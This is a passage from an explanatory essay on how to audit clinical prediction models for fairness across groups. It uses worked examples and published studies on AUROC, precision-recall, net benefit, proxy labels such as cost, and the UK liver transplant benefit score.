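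In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) set these faults aside by considering the best possible model, trained on unlimited data. They examined six ways in which groups can differ. In some, the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk whatever their group, while in others the link between characteristics and outcome differs between groups. The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the six.

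They also used US census data to compare models with and without access to race and ethnicity. Adding this information improved predictions of who had public health insurance in nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of who earned over $50,000. People with the same recorded characteristics but different race or ethnicity therefore often had different chances of having public insurance, and a model that ignored this was not the best available for them. An auditor can run the same comparison on a medical score to see whether using a single model for everyone is part of the problem, even if the hospital would never use race in the final version.

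### Benchmarks for a group's AUROC

One way to investigate a gap is to calculate the AUROC that a model should have in a group if its predicted risks are correct. The calculation uses the formula above, with the predicted risks in place of the true ones, and needs no outcomes. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) calls the result the model-based concordance. If a group's observed AUROC is low but matches this benchmark, it is low because the group's predicted risks are close together. If the observed AUROC is lower than the benchmark, the predictors are less informative in that group than the predicted risks imply.

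Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, illustrate the difference with a model that has one predictor and an AUROC of 0.740. The AUROC falls to 0.641 among patients for whom the predictor varies half as much. It falls by the same amount if the predictor varies as much as before but its link with the outcome is half as strong. The benchmark distinguishes these cases because it falls to 0.641 in the first but stays at 0.740 in the second.

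Benchmarks can also reveal a problem when two groups have the same AUROC. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes simulations in which a model had an AUROC of 0.92 both in the patients used to develop it and in a new population. The new patients varied more, so their benchmark was higher, at 0.96. The predictor was less informative for them, but their greater variety hid this by raising the AUROC.

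The same researchers used a second benchmark, the AUROC after refitting the model to the new patients with the same predictors. They used one trial to develop a model that predicts death after brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in that trial, and they then tested it in 14 other studies. Three of those studies show how to use the two benchmarks together.

| Study | Observed AUROC | Expected if the predicted risks were correct | After refitting the model |
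|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The AUROCs in SLIN and SAP are almost equal, but the causes differ. SLIN's patients were more alike than those in the original trial, and refitting would not have helped. SAP's patients were more varied, so the model should have done better than it did, and refitting would have raised its AUROC by 0.05. In PHARMOS, refitting would have recovered only 0.02 of the 0.06 shortfall, which suggests that the model's three predictors (age, movement and pupil reactions) were less informative there.

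The first benchmark can miss a faulty test because it is calculated from the predicted risks. In the blood test example, if a developer trained one model on both groups together, it would predict a risk of 42.5% for everyone with a high-risk result and 17.5% for everyone with a low-risk result. The benchmark in group B would be 0.65, well above the observed 0.56, and the shortfall would alert the auditor. If the developer then recalibrated the score by group, group B's predictions would become 35% and 25%, and the benchmark would fall to 0.56. Recalibration would make the shared list fairer, but it would also remove the sign that the test was faulty. An auditor should therefore calculate the benchmark both before and after recalibration.

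AUROC estimates are uncertain in small groups. Van Klaveren and colleagues proposed a version of the benchmark that adjusts for calibration in each group while also using data from the other groups. In simulations of 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, its typical error was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the ordinary AUROC, but it pulled every hospital's estimate towards the average. For the hospital with the lowest true AUROC, 0.664, the estimate was on average 0.05 too high. Fairness audits are largely meant to find such groups, so they should report the ordinary AUROC as well.

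### Adjusting for differences between patients

Matching discards patients who have no close counterpart, while reweighting keeps them but counts some patients more than others. Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population so that its mix of characteristics resembles one group's, then compare the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that group. For example, if group B differs in these characteristics only by being older, older patients from every group count for more. Any difference in performance that remains must have some cause other than age. In the census data, this kind of weighting explained more of the performance differences between groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public insurance.

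Even if reweighting removes the gap, a flaw in the model may have caused it. Suppose a model ranks patients with kidney disease badly because few of them were in its training data, and kidney disease is common in group B. The model will rank such patients equally badly in group A. Reweighting for kidney disease would remove the gap, and an auditor could then blame the case mix for an error that more training data might have fixed. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish poor fit from real differences between populations.

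A third approach, covariate-adjusted AUROC, compares each case only with non-cases who share some characteristic. Notes on the C statistic from the University of Edinburgh say that one would usually expect the two patients in a pair to be the same age and sex, because otherwise the statistic may be misleadingly high. But the adjusted AUROC does not measure how well the score ranks patients who differ in that characteristic. Suppose the higher-risk half of each group, A and B, is the older half. Every pair of patients of the same age is then a tie, so the age-adjusted AUROC is 0.5 in both groups and the gap is zero. A hospital would learn that the score adds nothing to age. But if the hospital ranked old and young patients together, the score would still find group A's cases more easily than group B's.

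Adjustment can also hide the injustice that an auditor is looking for. Suppose both groups have the same true risks, half at 10% and half at 50%, but the hospital gives the accurate blood test to 80% of group A and only 20% of group B, and everyone else gets the faulty one. With calibrated scores, the AUROC would be 0.73 in group A and 0.62 in group B. Group B's cases are harder to find only because of the unequal testing. Matching patients by type of test would eliminate this gap, because within each type the score works equally well in both groups.

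Ladhania and colleagues recommend a matched analysis whenever researchers report AUROCs by group. That is sensible if the report also includes the unmatched figures and states what the researchers matched on. Adjusting in stages would be more informative, first for age and illness, then for factors that depend on the health system, such as which tests a patient received or how much of the record is missing. A gap that closes only at the second stage points to unequal care. The first stage can also hide effects of poor care, since poor care can make people ill, and researchers can't use a statistical method to decide how much of a group's illness a hospital should treat as given.

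### If nobody can close the gap

The cause of a gap makes little difference to the patients who lose out. Suppose groups A and B in the first example share one list with 200 places. Ranking by exact risk gives 100 places to group A's patients at 50% risk and 100 to group B's patients at 35% risk. The programme then reaches 50 of the 60 cases in group A and 35 of the 60 in group B. With only 100 places, it reaches the same 50 in group A and none in group B. Group B is worse served, even though the two groups have the same average risk and the score contains no errors.

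By Petersen and colleagues' standard, the score is unfair because it is less informative about group B. They also stress that a score can have both equal calibration and equal AUROCs, which is true in general. On the facts available here, however, the only way to achieve both would be to make the score less informative about group A.

The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If the spread of risk explains the gap, retraining on the same information will not help. The hospital could still reserve some of its 100 places for group B, but the programme would then reach fewer cases overall.

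Before making that choice, the hospital should find out whether it could learn more about group B. "Unavoidable" only means that nobody could do better with the information used so far. If group B's risks really range from 10% to 50% but a faulty test hides this, an accurate test would let a programme with 200 places reach 50 cases in each group, 15 more than before, without taking any from group A.

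## Who gets a place when only the top of the list is served

A programme with room for 5% of its patients serves only the top of its list, but AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients across the whole list. Two groups can therefore have the same AUROC even when the programme finds a much larger share of one group's cases than of the other's.

### Equal AUROCs, unequal results

Suppose that non-cases in groups A and B have the same scores, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group A's cases have a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of 1, as in earlier examples. Group B's cases have a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 2, so some have very high scores and others look just like non-cases. The AUROCs are equal:

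AUROC in A = Φ(1.19 / √(1² + 1²)) = 0.80

AUROC in B = Φ(1.88 / √(1² + 2²)) = 0.80

A cutoff of 1.645 flags 5% of the non-cases in each group. It also flags about 32% of the cases in group A, from Φ(1.19 − 1.645), and about 55% of the cases in group B, from Φ((1.88 − 1.645) / 2).

| Share of non-cases flagged | Group A's cases caught | Group B's cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 55% |
| 10% | 46% | 62% |
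| 31% | 76% | 76% |
| 50% | 88% | 83% |

The two ROC curves cross where the programme flags about 31% of non-cases. The score works better for group A below that point on the list, and in the AUROC this offsets the worse results for group A at the top. A programme with few places selects only people above that point.

If both groups are on one list, and each has 1,000 cases and 10,000 non-cases, a programme with room for 5% of patients has 1,100 places. About 415 go to group A and 685 to group B, and the programme finds about 200 of group A's cases and 470 of group B's. Differences in calibration explain only a little of this gap. The same score corresponds to a slightly different risk in each group, but if the programme ranked patients by the true risk for their group at their score, it would still find only about 230 cases in group A and about 450 in group B.

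### Measures that look at the cut

The most direct measure is sensitivity at capacity, the share of a group's cases who get a place. Here it is 20% in group A and 47% in group B. The comparison of Black and White patients in the top tenth of Coley's suicide-risk list used this kind of measure. Its weakness is that it can't distinguish whether a group's sensitivity is low because the score ranks its cases badly, because its scores are too low overall, or because its patients really face less risk.

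The share of places is easier to measure because staff can count who is on the list without waiting for outcomes. Group A gets 38% of the places although it has half of the cases. But the share does not show which patients in a group get the places. If the programme gave each group half of the places but filled group A's 550 at random, it would find about 50 of group A's cases instead of 200.

Partial AUROC is the area under part of the ROC curve, such as the part where the programme flags no more than 5% of non-cases. The area under that part can be at most 0.05, and in the example it is 0.010 for group A and 0.023 for group B. Dividing by 0.05 gives the average sensitivity over that part, about 21% and 46%. This average depends less on one exact cutoff, which is useful if capacity may change a little.

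Partial AUROC is still calculated within each group, so adding a constant to every score in one group does not change it. It is also hard to choose one range of false-positive rates that suits both groups on a shared list. In the earlier example in which group B's scores all rose by 1, the programme gave places to about 3% of group A's non-cases and 18% of group B's. An auditor who stopped at a false-positive rate of 5% would have left out most of the non-cases in group B who got a place.

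### Exact risks and unequal representation

Petersen and colleagues argue that a list can be unfair even when the whole ROC curve is the same in both groups. They imagine two groups of equal size, one with a base rate of two thirds and the other with one third. The score gives everyone their true risk, so calibration is perfect. But depending on where the list stops, one group or the other gets far fewer places than its share of the cases.

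A small example with the same base rates shows why. Each group has 90 patients.

| | Risk 80% | Risk 50% | Risk 20% | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 50 patients, 40 cases | 40 patients, 20 cases | none | 60 |
| Lower-risk group | none | 40 patients, 20 cases | 50 patients, 10 cases | 30 |

In each group, the upper risk level contains two thirds of the cases and one third of the non-cases, so the ROC curves are identical, with an AUROC of 0.67. The lower-risk group has one third of all cases, but if there are 50 places, it gets none of the places. With 130 places, enough for everyone at 50% or above, it gets 40, or 31%. If there is room for all 180 patients, it gets half the places, and the higher-risk group's share of places is smaller than its share of cases.

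Petersen and colleagues summarise this in a measure they call expected under-representation. For a group *g*, it is

average over cutoffs of min(1, *g*'s share of places / *g*'s share of cases),

where each cutoff is the score of a randomly drawn patient. The name is confusing, because 1 means that the group never gets less than its share and lower values are worse. In the example it is 0.69 for the lower-risk group and 0.93 for the higher-risk group. Like AUROC, it averages over cutoffs that a programme may never use. A value of 0.69 sounds tolerable, but with 50 places the lower-risk group gets nothing.

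### Is it unfair if the risks are right?

Suppose the programme has 50 places and divides them between the groups in proportion to their cases. It would give about 33 places to the higher-risk group and 17 to the lower-risk group, and would reach about 35 cases instead of 40. It would still reach 44% of the cases in the higher-risk group and only 28% in the other, because the 17 places would go to patients with a 50% risk. Giving cases in both groups an equal chance of help would require moving still more places to the lower-risk group, and the programme would then reach about 33 cases.

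The original list does not seem unfair to any patient. Everyone who gets a place has a risk of 80%, and nobody in the lower-risk group has a risk above 50%, so no patient loses a place to someone with a lower risk. If risk is the right basis for priority and the hospital knows it exactly, unequal representation seems to result from scarcity rather than bias.

One could argue for reserving places because the lower-risk group's 30 cases will go without help every year that capacity stays at 50, and because a public service owes something to each community it serves. This is a serious argument, but it concerns what the programme should aim for, and a different score would not settle it. Petersen and colleagues offer the target as one example and call the list in their illustration only potentially unfair. Their broader conclusion, that ranking people directly by predicted risk is likely to be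 unfair, depends on accepting some target of this kind. They suggest that a model could report both an estimated risk and a separate suggested rank for each patient.

### The depression registry

The argument is stronger when the risks are only rough estimates, as in Petersen and colleagues' own study of depression. From a national registry of people aged 15 and over, they built two cohorts of about 240,000 each, half of whom had a diagnosis of major depression that year. They used one cohort for training and two thirds of the other for testing. They examined every group with at least 2,000 people in the test data, including narrow ones such as men aged 20 to 25 with little education.

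The model was very well calibrated overall, but it tended to select people from groups with higher AUROCs first. It used only demographic information, which probably explains some of the differences in AUROC. Young men with little education share their sex, age and schooling, so the model has little else to tell them apart. Clinical records might well identify those at high risk. Unlike the patients in the exact-risk example, people in such a group may have a fair complaint, because someone with a lower true risk may have been selected ahead of them and the health service could have found this out.

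The study's design also makes it hard to apply the shares of places to a real programme. Half of the people in the data had depression, but most people in the general population do not. In a real programme, people without the diagnosis would take up many more of the places, and each group's share of the places would shift towards its share of the false alarms.

### Precision and recall

When an outcome is rare, many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to AUROC. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of selected patients who are cases, and so the share of a programme's places that go to people who need them. The area is often calculated as average precision, by working down the list, noting the precision at each case and taking the mean.

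In the original table of eight patients, the cases are in positions 1, 3 and 5. The precision at those positions is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.76. Moving C above B raises it to 0.87, while moving E above D raises it only to 0.81. Both changes raise AUROC by the same amount, but only the first changes who gets a place in a programme with two places, so average precision is the better guide here.

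*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision alongside AUROC for this reason, as a measure of performance among the highest-ranked patients. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early oesophageal cancer, points out that even a low false positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when few patients have the disease. It adds that neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows this workload by itself.

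The trouble for a fairness audit is that precision depends on the base rate. If *π* is the base rate,

precision = sensitivity × *π* / [sensitivity × *π* + false positive rate × (1 − *π*)].

In the example with exact risks, the upper risk level has a precision of 80% in the higher-risk group and 50% in the lower-risk group. The average precision is 0.76 and 0.44, respectively. The two groups have identical ROC curves, so the gap in average precision does not reflect a difference in ranking quality.

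For rare outcomes, Petersen and colleagues use a rescaled version, the area under the precision-recall-gain curve. It replaces precision with

precision gain = (precision − *π*) / [(1 − *π*) × precision],

which is 0.5 at the upper risk level in both groups. The other axis undergoes the same rescaling, though, and there the two groups come apart again. At the same point on the ROC curve, recall gain is 0 in the higher-risk group and 0.75 in the lower-risk group. The rescaling therefore removes only part of the problem.

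### Does AUPRC favour high-risk groups?

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the idea that AUPRC is generally better for rare outcomes. They found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without citing anything. Their central result writes both areas as averages over the scores *t* of the cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

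AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of patients above *t*]

FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate if the list stops at *t*. The only difference between AUPRC and AUROC that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides FPR(*t*) by the share of patients above *t*. That share is small near the top, so ranking a non-case above a case there lowers AUPRC a great deal. The choice between the two metrics therefore depends on whether errors at the top are worse than errors elsewhere, not on how rare cases are.

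A group with a high base rate usually supplies most of the patients at the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the score is calibrated in the lower-risk group and that group's base rate is close enough to zero, the swap of two adjacent patients in the ranking that would raise AUPRC most is between two patients in the higher-risk group. A developer who chooses between models by their overall AUPRC may therefore keep improving the ranking of the higher-risk group and neglect the other.

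They tested this in a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step, the simulation compared 15 random reshuffles of the list and kept the best one. Choosing by AUROC raised both groups' AUROCs together, but choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC of the group with the 1% base rate. The conditions were extreme because that group had only 100 patients, and so about one case. Results were mixed in four public datasets, where base rates differed less. Across eight comparisons by sex and race, AUPRC tended to favour the higher-risk group more strongly when the base rates were further apart (rank correlation 0.905).

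McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for sharing scarce resources among different groups. They concede that errors near the top of the list matter more in this setting, but consider AUPRC's bias towards high-risk groups too great a risk. Their case against choosing a model by one AUPRC for all patients is convincing, but their case for AUROC is weaker. By their own account, the ideal measure here would give priority to errors near the top within each group, which AUROC does not do. AUROC could not distinguish the group with 32% of its cases caught from the group with 55%, whereas sensitivity at capacity can when it is calculated for each group.

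Matos and colleagues also advise against comparing AUPRC across groups. They object that it favours groups with more cases and that it mixes discrimination with clinical usefulness. They also object that some incorrect models can achieve the best possible AUPRC, but they acknowledge that the same is true of AUROC, so this is no reason to prefer one to the other.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) rejects the ROC curve altogether because sensitivity and the false positive rate are conditional on the outcome, which a doctor choosing a treatment doesn't yet know. The doctor needs the chance of the outcome given the score. This argument is right for a decision about one patient, but an auditor checking how many of each group's cases the programme missed has a good reason to condition on the outcome.

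### Net benefit in each group

None of these measures takes account of how much good a place does for a case or how much harm it does to a non-case. Net benefit does, by subtracting a penalty for every non-case selected:

net benefit = (cases selected − *w* × non-cases selected) / number of patients, with *w* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

Here *t* is a risk threshold, the level of risk at which the expected benefit of help equals the expected harm. A threshold of 10% makes *w* one ninth, so finding one case is worth nine unnecessary interventions, compared with one at a threshold of 50%.

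The capacity cut does not determine this threshold. In the example with 1,100 places, the cut fell at a risk of roughly 30%, but that depended on the number of places, and the help might be worthwhile at a risk of 5%. Each group has about 215 non-cases among those selected. With a threshold of 10%, group A's 200 cases are worth about 176 after the penalty and group B's 470 about 446. With a threshold of 50%, group B is still well ahead at 255, but group A falls to −15, meaning that its patients would be slightly better off without the programme.

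Capacity also limits how much net benefit a programme can achieve. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that remains under this limit the realized net benefit. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model selects patients for an intensive-care unit with only three free beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but at a higher penalty for each false positive.

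Ordinary net benefit is a poor basis for comparing groups, because helping nobody scores zero in every group even though it hurts a group with many cases more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the group's starting position:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − *π* + *λ* × net benefit,

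where *λ* is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 for useless to 1 for a complete cure. A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1, and a group made up entirely of untreated cases scores 0.

Judging a list by subgroup net benefit instead of expected under-representation can reverse which group appears worse off. In the exact-risk example with 50 places, a threshold of 10% and a treatment that is half effective, the higher-risk group gets every place and has a subgroup net benefit of 0.55, while the lower-risk group gets none and has 0.67. The lower-risk group is worse off by expected under-representation, but by subgroup net benefit the higher-risk group is worse off even with every place, so there is no case for taking places away from it.

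Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on two models built from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first used a 15% risk threshold to select people for a diabetes prevention course. A version that included ethnicity as a predictor narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 48 units per 10,000 people, compared with offering the course to nobody. One unit is the difference between one person staying healthy and one developing untreated diabetes. A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and gave them 32 units per 10,000 less benefit than the version with it.

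The second model selected people for lung cancer scans. At its threshold of 1.5%, it selected just under 5% of the cohort, and groups at every level of deprivation benefited. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then limited scans to 3% or 1% of people and varied the cutoff for the most deprived fifth separately from the cutoff for everyone else. At the 3% limit, the choice of cutoffs could change the benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth, but by only 0.8 per 10,000 for the whole population.

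They call the difference in overall benefit very small, but the programme's total benefit is also small. With no limit on scans, the benefit was 5.0 per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth and no more than 2.1 for any other fifth, which averages to at most about 2.7. A loss of 0.8 would be at least about 30% of that. The loss may still be worth accepting to help the people with the most lung cancer, but whoever sets the cutoffs should know how much of the programme's benefit they are giving up.

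## When the recorded outcome is not the need

Every AUROC is calculated against a recorded outcome, such as a hospital stay, a diagnosis or a bill. That outcome is a proxy label if it stands in for something else, such as the need the programme is meant to address, and the two may not match. If the proxy is poor, a score can rank the patients in each group perfectly by the recorded outcome but poorly by need, and the AUROC gap will still be zero.

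### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyses its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified for its programme the patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

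At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

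Both findings can be true because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that could explain the difference, such as transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors.

They estimated in two ways how a correction would change the programme. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm would probably raise it less. The swaps went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff could never gain a place, and they relied on patients' actual health, which a model would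 have to predict.

The other estimate came from training three new models on the same data with different labels. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label the model predicts | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
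| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other measures changed much less. Doctors' judgement was a weak substitute for a better label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

### What an AUROC against cost could have shown

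Cost is an amount, not a yes-or-no outcome, so an auditor would first have to define a case, perhaps as a patient whose costs are in the top 3%. Comparing AUROCs could then show whether the algorithm identified high-cost patients equally well in both groups, which would be useful if the programme aimed only to save money. The comparison could not show that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same costs.

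Replacing cost with a measure of health would not be enough if the auditor still computed AUROC only within each group. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition for White patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and a score predicts cost exactly. Within each group, patients with more conditions have higher scores, so the AUROC is 1 for both groups even if a case is defined as a patient with at least four conditions. But a Black patient with five conditions has a score of $7,500 and ranks below a White patient with four, whose score is $8,000. To find this error, the auditor needs both a label that measures health and a comparison between groups, such as xAUC or the average health of Black and White patients with the same score.

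Cost was a standard outcome to predict at the time. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias in a nationally representative US survey and in models trained on that survey to predict high spending.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried predicting a combined index of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is encouraging, although a model trained partly to predict health should do better on a test of health.

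### Missed diagnoses

Even when a programme predicts the right illness, its records may list some people who have it as non-cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have the illness and that doctors miss half of them at random. The records then show 10 cases and 90 non-cases, but 10 of those 90 have the illness.

If the score's true AUROC is 0.80, a recorded case outranks a true non-case 80% of the time. Against a missed case, it has only an even chance, because both patients are cases and chance alone decided which one the doctor diagnosed. One recorded non-case in nine is a missed case, so

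measured AUROC = 8/9 × 0.80 + 1/9 × 0.50 ≈ 0.77.

More generally, if *u* is the share of recorded non-cases who are really cases,

measured AUROC = (1 − *u*) × true AUROC + *u* × ½.

The effect is larger when the illness is more common. If half of all patients have it and doctors miss half of those, *u* is one third and the measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If only 1% have it and doctors still miss half, the measured AUROC remains 0.80 to two decimal places.

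A group whose doctors miss more cases can therefore have a lower measured AUROC even though the score orders its patients just as well. The larger danger arises when both groups are ranked on one list, because recalibrating the score by group removes an error only if the recorded outcomes are right. Suppose a score gives everyone their true risk, but doctors miss half of the cases in group B and none in group A. Compared with the records, group B's scores would seem twice as high as they should be. An auditor who recalibrated by group would halve them, so a patient from group B with a true risk of 40% would be scored at 20% and ranked below a patient from group A with a true risk of 25%.

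### Contact with care as a predictor

Doctors are less likely to miss a case in someone they see often, and many models use the number of past visits as a predictor. Including that predictor can raise the AUROC measured on recorded diagnoses while making the score worse at ranking patients by need.

Half of the same 100 patients might see a doctor often and the other half rarely, regardless of how ill they are. Doctors diagnose all 10 cases among the frequent visitors and none of the 10 cases among the rest. A developer adds visit frequency to the model, which learns to rank every frequent visitor above everyone else. Within each half, the order is unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.80.

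All the recorded cases are now frequent visitors. The score ranks them above the 50 patients who rarely visit every time, and above the 40 non-cases who also visit often in 80% of comparisons. The measured AUROC is therefore (40 × 0.80 + 50 × 1) / 90, or 0.91. The true AUROC counts the missed cases as cases. In half of all pairs of a true case and a true non-case, both patients visit often or both visit rarely, and the score ranks 80% of these pairs correctly. In a quarter of the pairs, only the case visits often, and the score is always right. In the last quarter, only the non-case visits often, and the score is always wrong. The true AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.65.

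| | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Score without visits | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Score with visits | 0.65 | 0.91 |

If everyone in another group visited often and was diagnosed correctly, that group's measured AUROC would be 0.80. An auditor would conclude that the score worked better for the group with the missed diagnoses, even though a programme with few places would reach none of the patients whose illness doctors had missed.

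The choice of label can matter a lot when predicting diabetes. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a US health survey in which people reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also took a blood test. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Measured against a label that also counted people whose blood test showed diabetes, the model's risk estimates were too low in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Including race and ethnicity did not prevent this, because the model was still predicting who gets a diagnosis.

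Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that a developer should leave out a predictor if, among people who are alike in all other predictors, it is linked in opposite directions to the proxy and the true outcome. Their proof concerns squared error, but they found the same pattern with AUROC in simulations based on arrest records.

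They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Two models predicted cost, one using all 150 available predictors and the other using the 128 that remained after demographics and past costs were removed. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients.

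*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a warning from Obermeyer and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that an algorithm whose target is a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. That may well be true, but the choice of inputs can still make the bias larger or smaller, which matters to a hospital that has no better label.

### Risk is not benefit

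Even if the label is exactly right and the score ranks everyone by true risk, the programme may still choose the wrong patients, because those at highest risk are not always the ones it can help most. If a programme lowers one patient's risk of a hospital stay from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 15%, the second patient gains three times as much but ranks lower.

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems bridge this gap by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from care management. An AUROC cannot test this assumption, because no record shows which patients benefited and an auditor therefore cannot sort them into cases and non-cases. Benefit is the difference between what happens to a patient with help and without it, and nobody can observe both. A hospital could learn more by offering some places at random and comparing outcomes at different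 scores, but that would give average benefits for sets of patients, not a label for each person.

Transplant services have long faced this choice. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and others, describes a conflict between urgency and capacity to benefit. Giving the next liver to the sickest patient helps the person most likely to die without it, but very sick patients often do worse after the operation.

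### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

The UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by predicted benefit since March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. Each liver is now meant to go to the patient "most likely to benefit from it", according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The agency expected this to add years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme covers livers donated after brain death, while centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

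The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. One model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts how long they would survive with the transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions over five years. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in a simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gained the most years of life.

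The dispute is about younger patients. Among people assessed at Scotland's transplant unit, those aged 60 or over had liver disease about as severe as those aged 25 to 49. But the model predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older patients and 861 days for the younger ones. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The median predicted benefit was therefore 1,317 days for the older patients, nearly twice the 706 days for the younger ones.

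The five-year limit is part of the explanation. Five years is 1,826 days, and both age groups come close to that maximum after a transplant. A younger patient gets no credit for the decades that may follow. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, says that this underestimates the benefit for younger people.

The time horizon can change which patient goes first. In an invented example, a 35-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live nine months without one and 12 years with one. Over five years, a transplant adds 2.5 years for the younger patient and 4.25 for the older one, so the older patient goes first. Over a lifetime, it adds 27.5 years for the younger patient and 11.25 for the older one, so the order reverses. Five-year survival is a proxy label here, as cost was in the care-management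 algorithm.

One reasonable argument for still putting the older patient first is that the 35-year-old can probably survive until another liver becomes available, and the 65-year-old cannot. If both eventually get a liver, this order saves more life than the reverse. But the younger patient's turn may never come, because new patients with higher scores keep joining the list. The joint statement includes an account from someone who waited more than three years, became too ill to work and received a transplant at 39.

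Data with longer follow-up suggest that the score exaggerates how much more older patients benefit, but they do not show that the youngest patients gain most. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had a transplant with people who did not. The difference in average survival was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years from 70. These averages also count survival only up to a fixed limit, so they still miss some of the benefit for young people, and patients who never received a transplant may have differed in other ways.

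The effect on deaths is also less clear than the simulation suggested. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% in the periods since.

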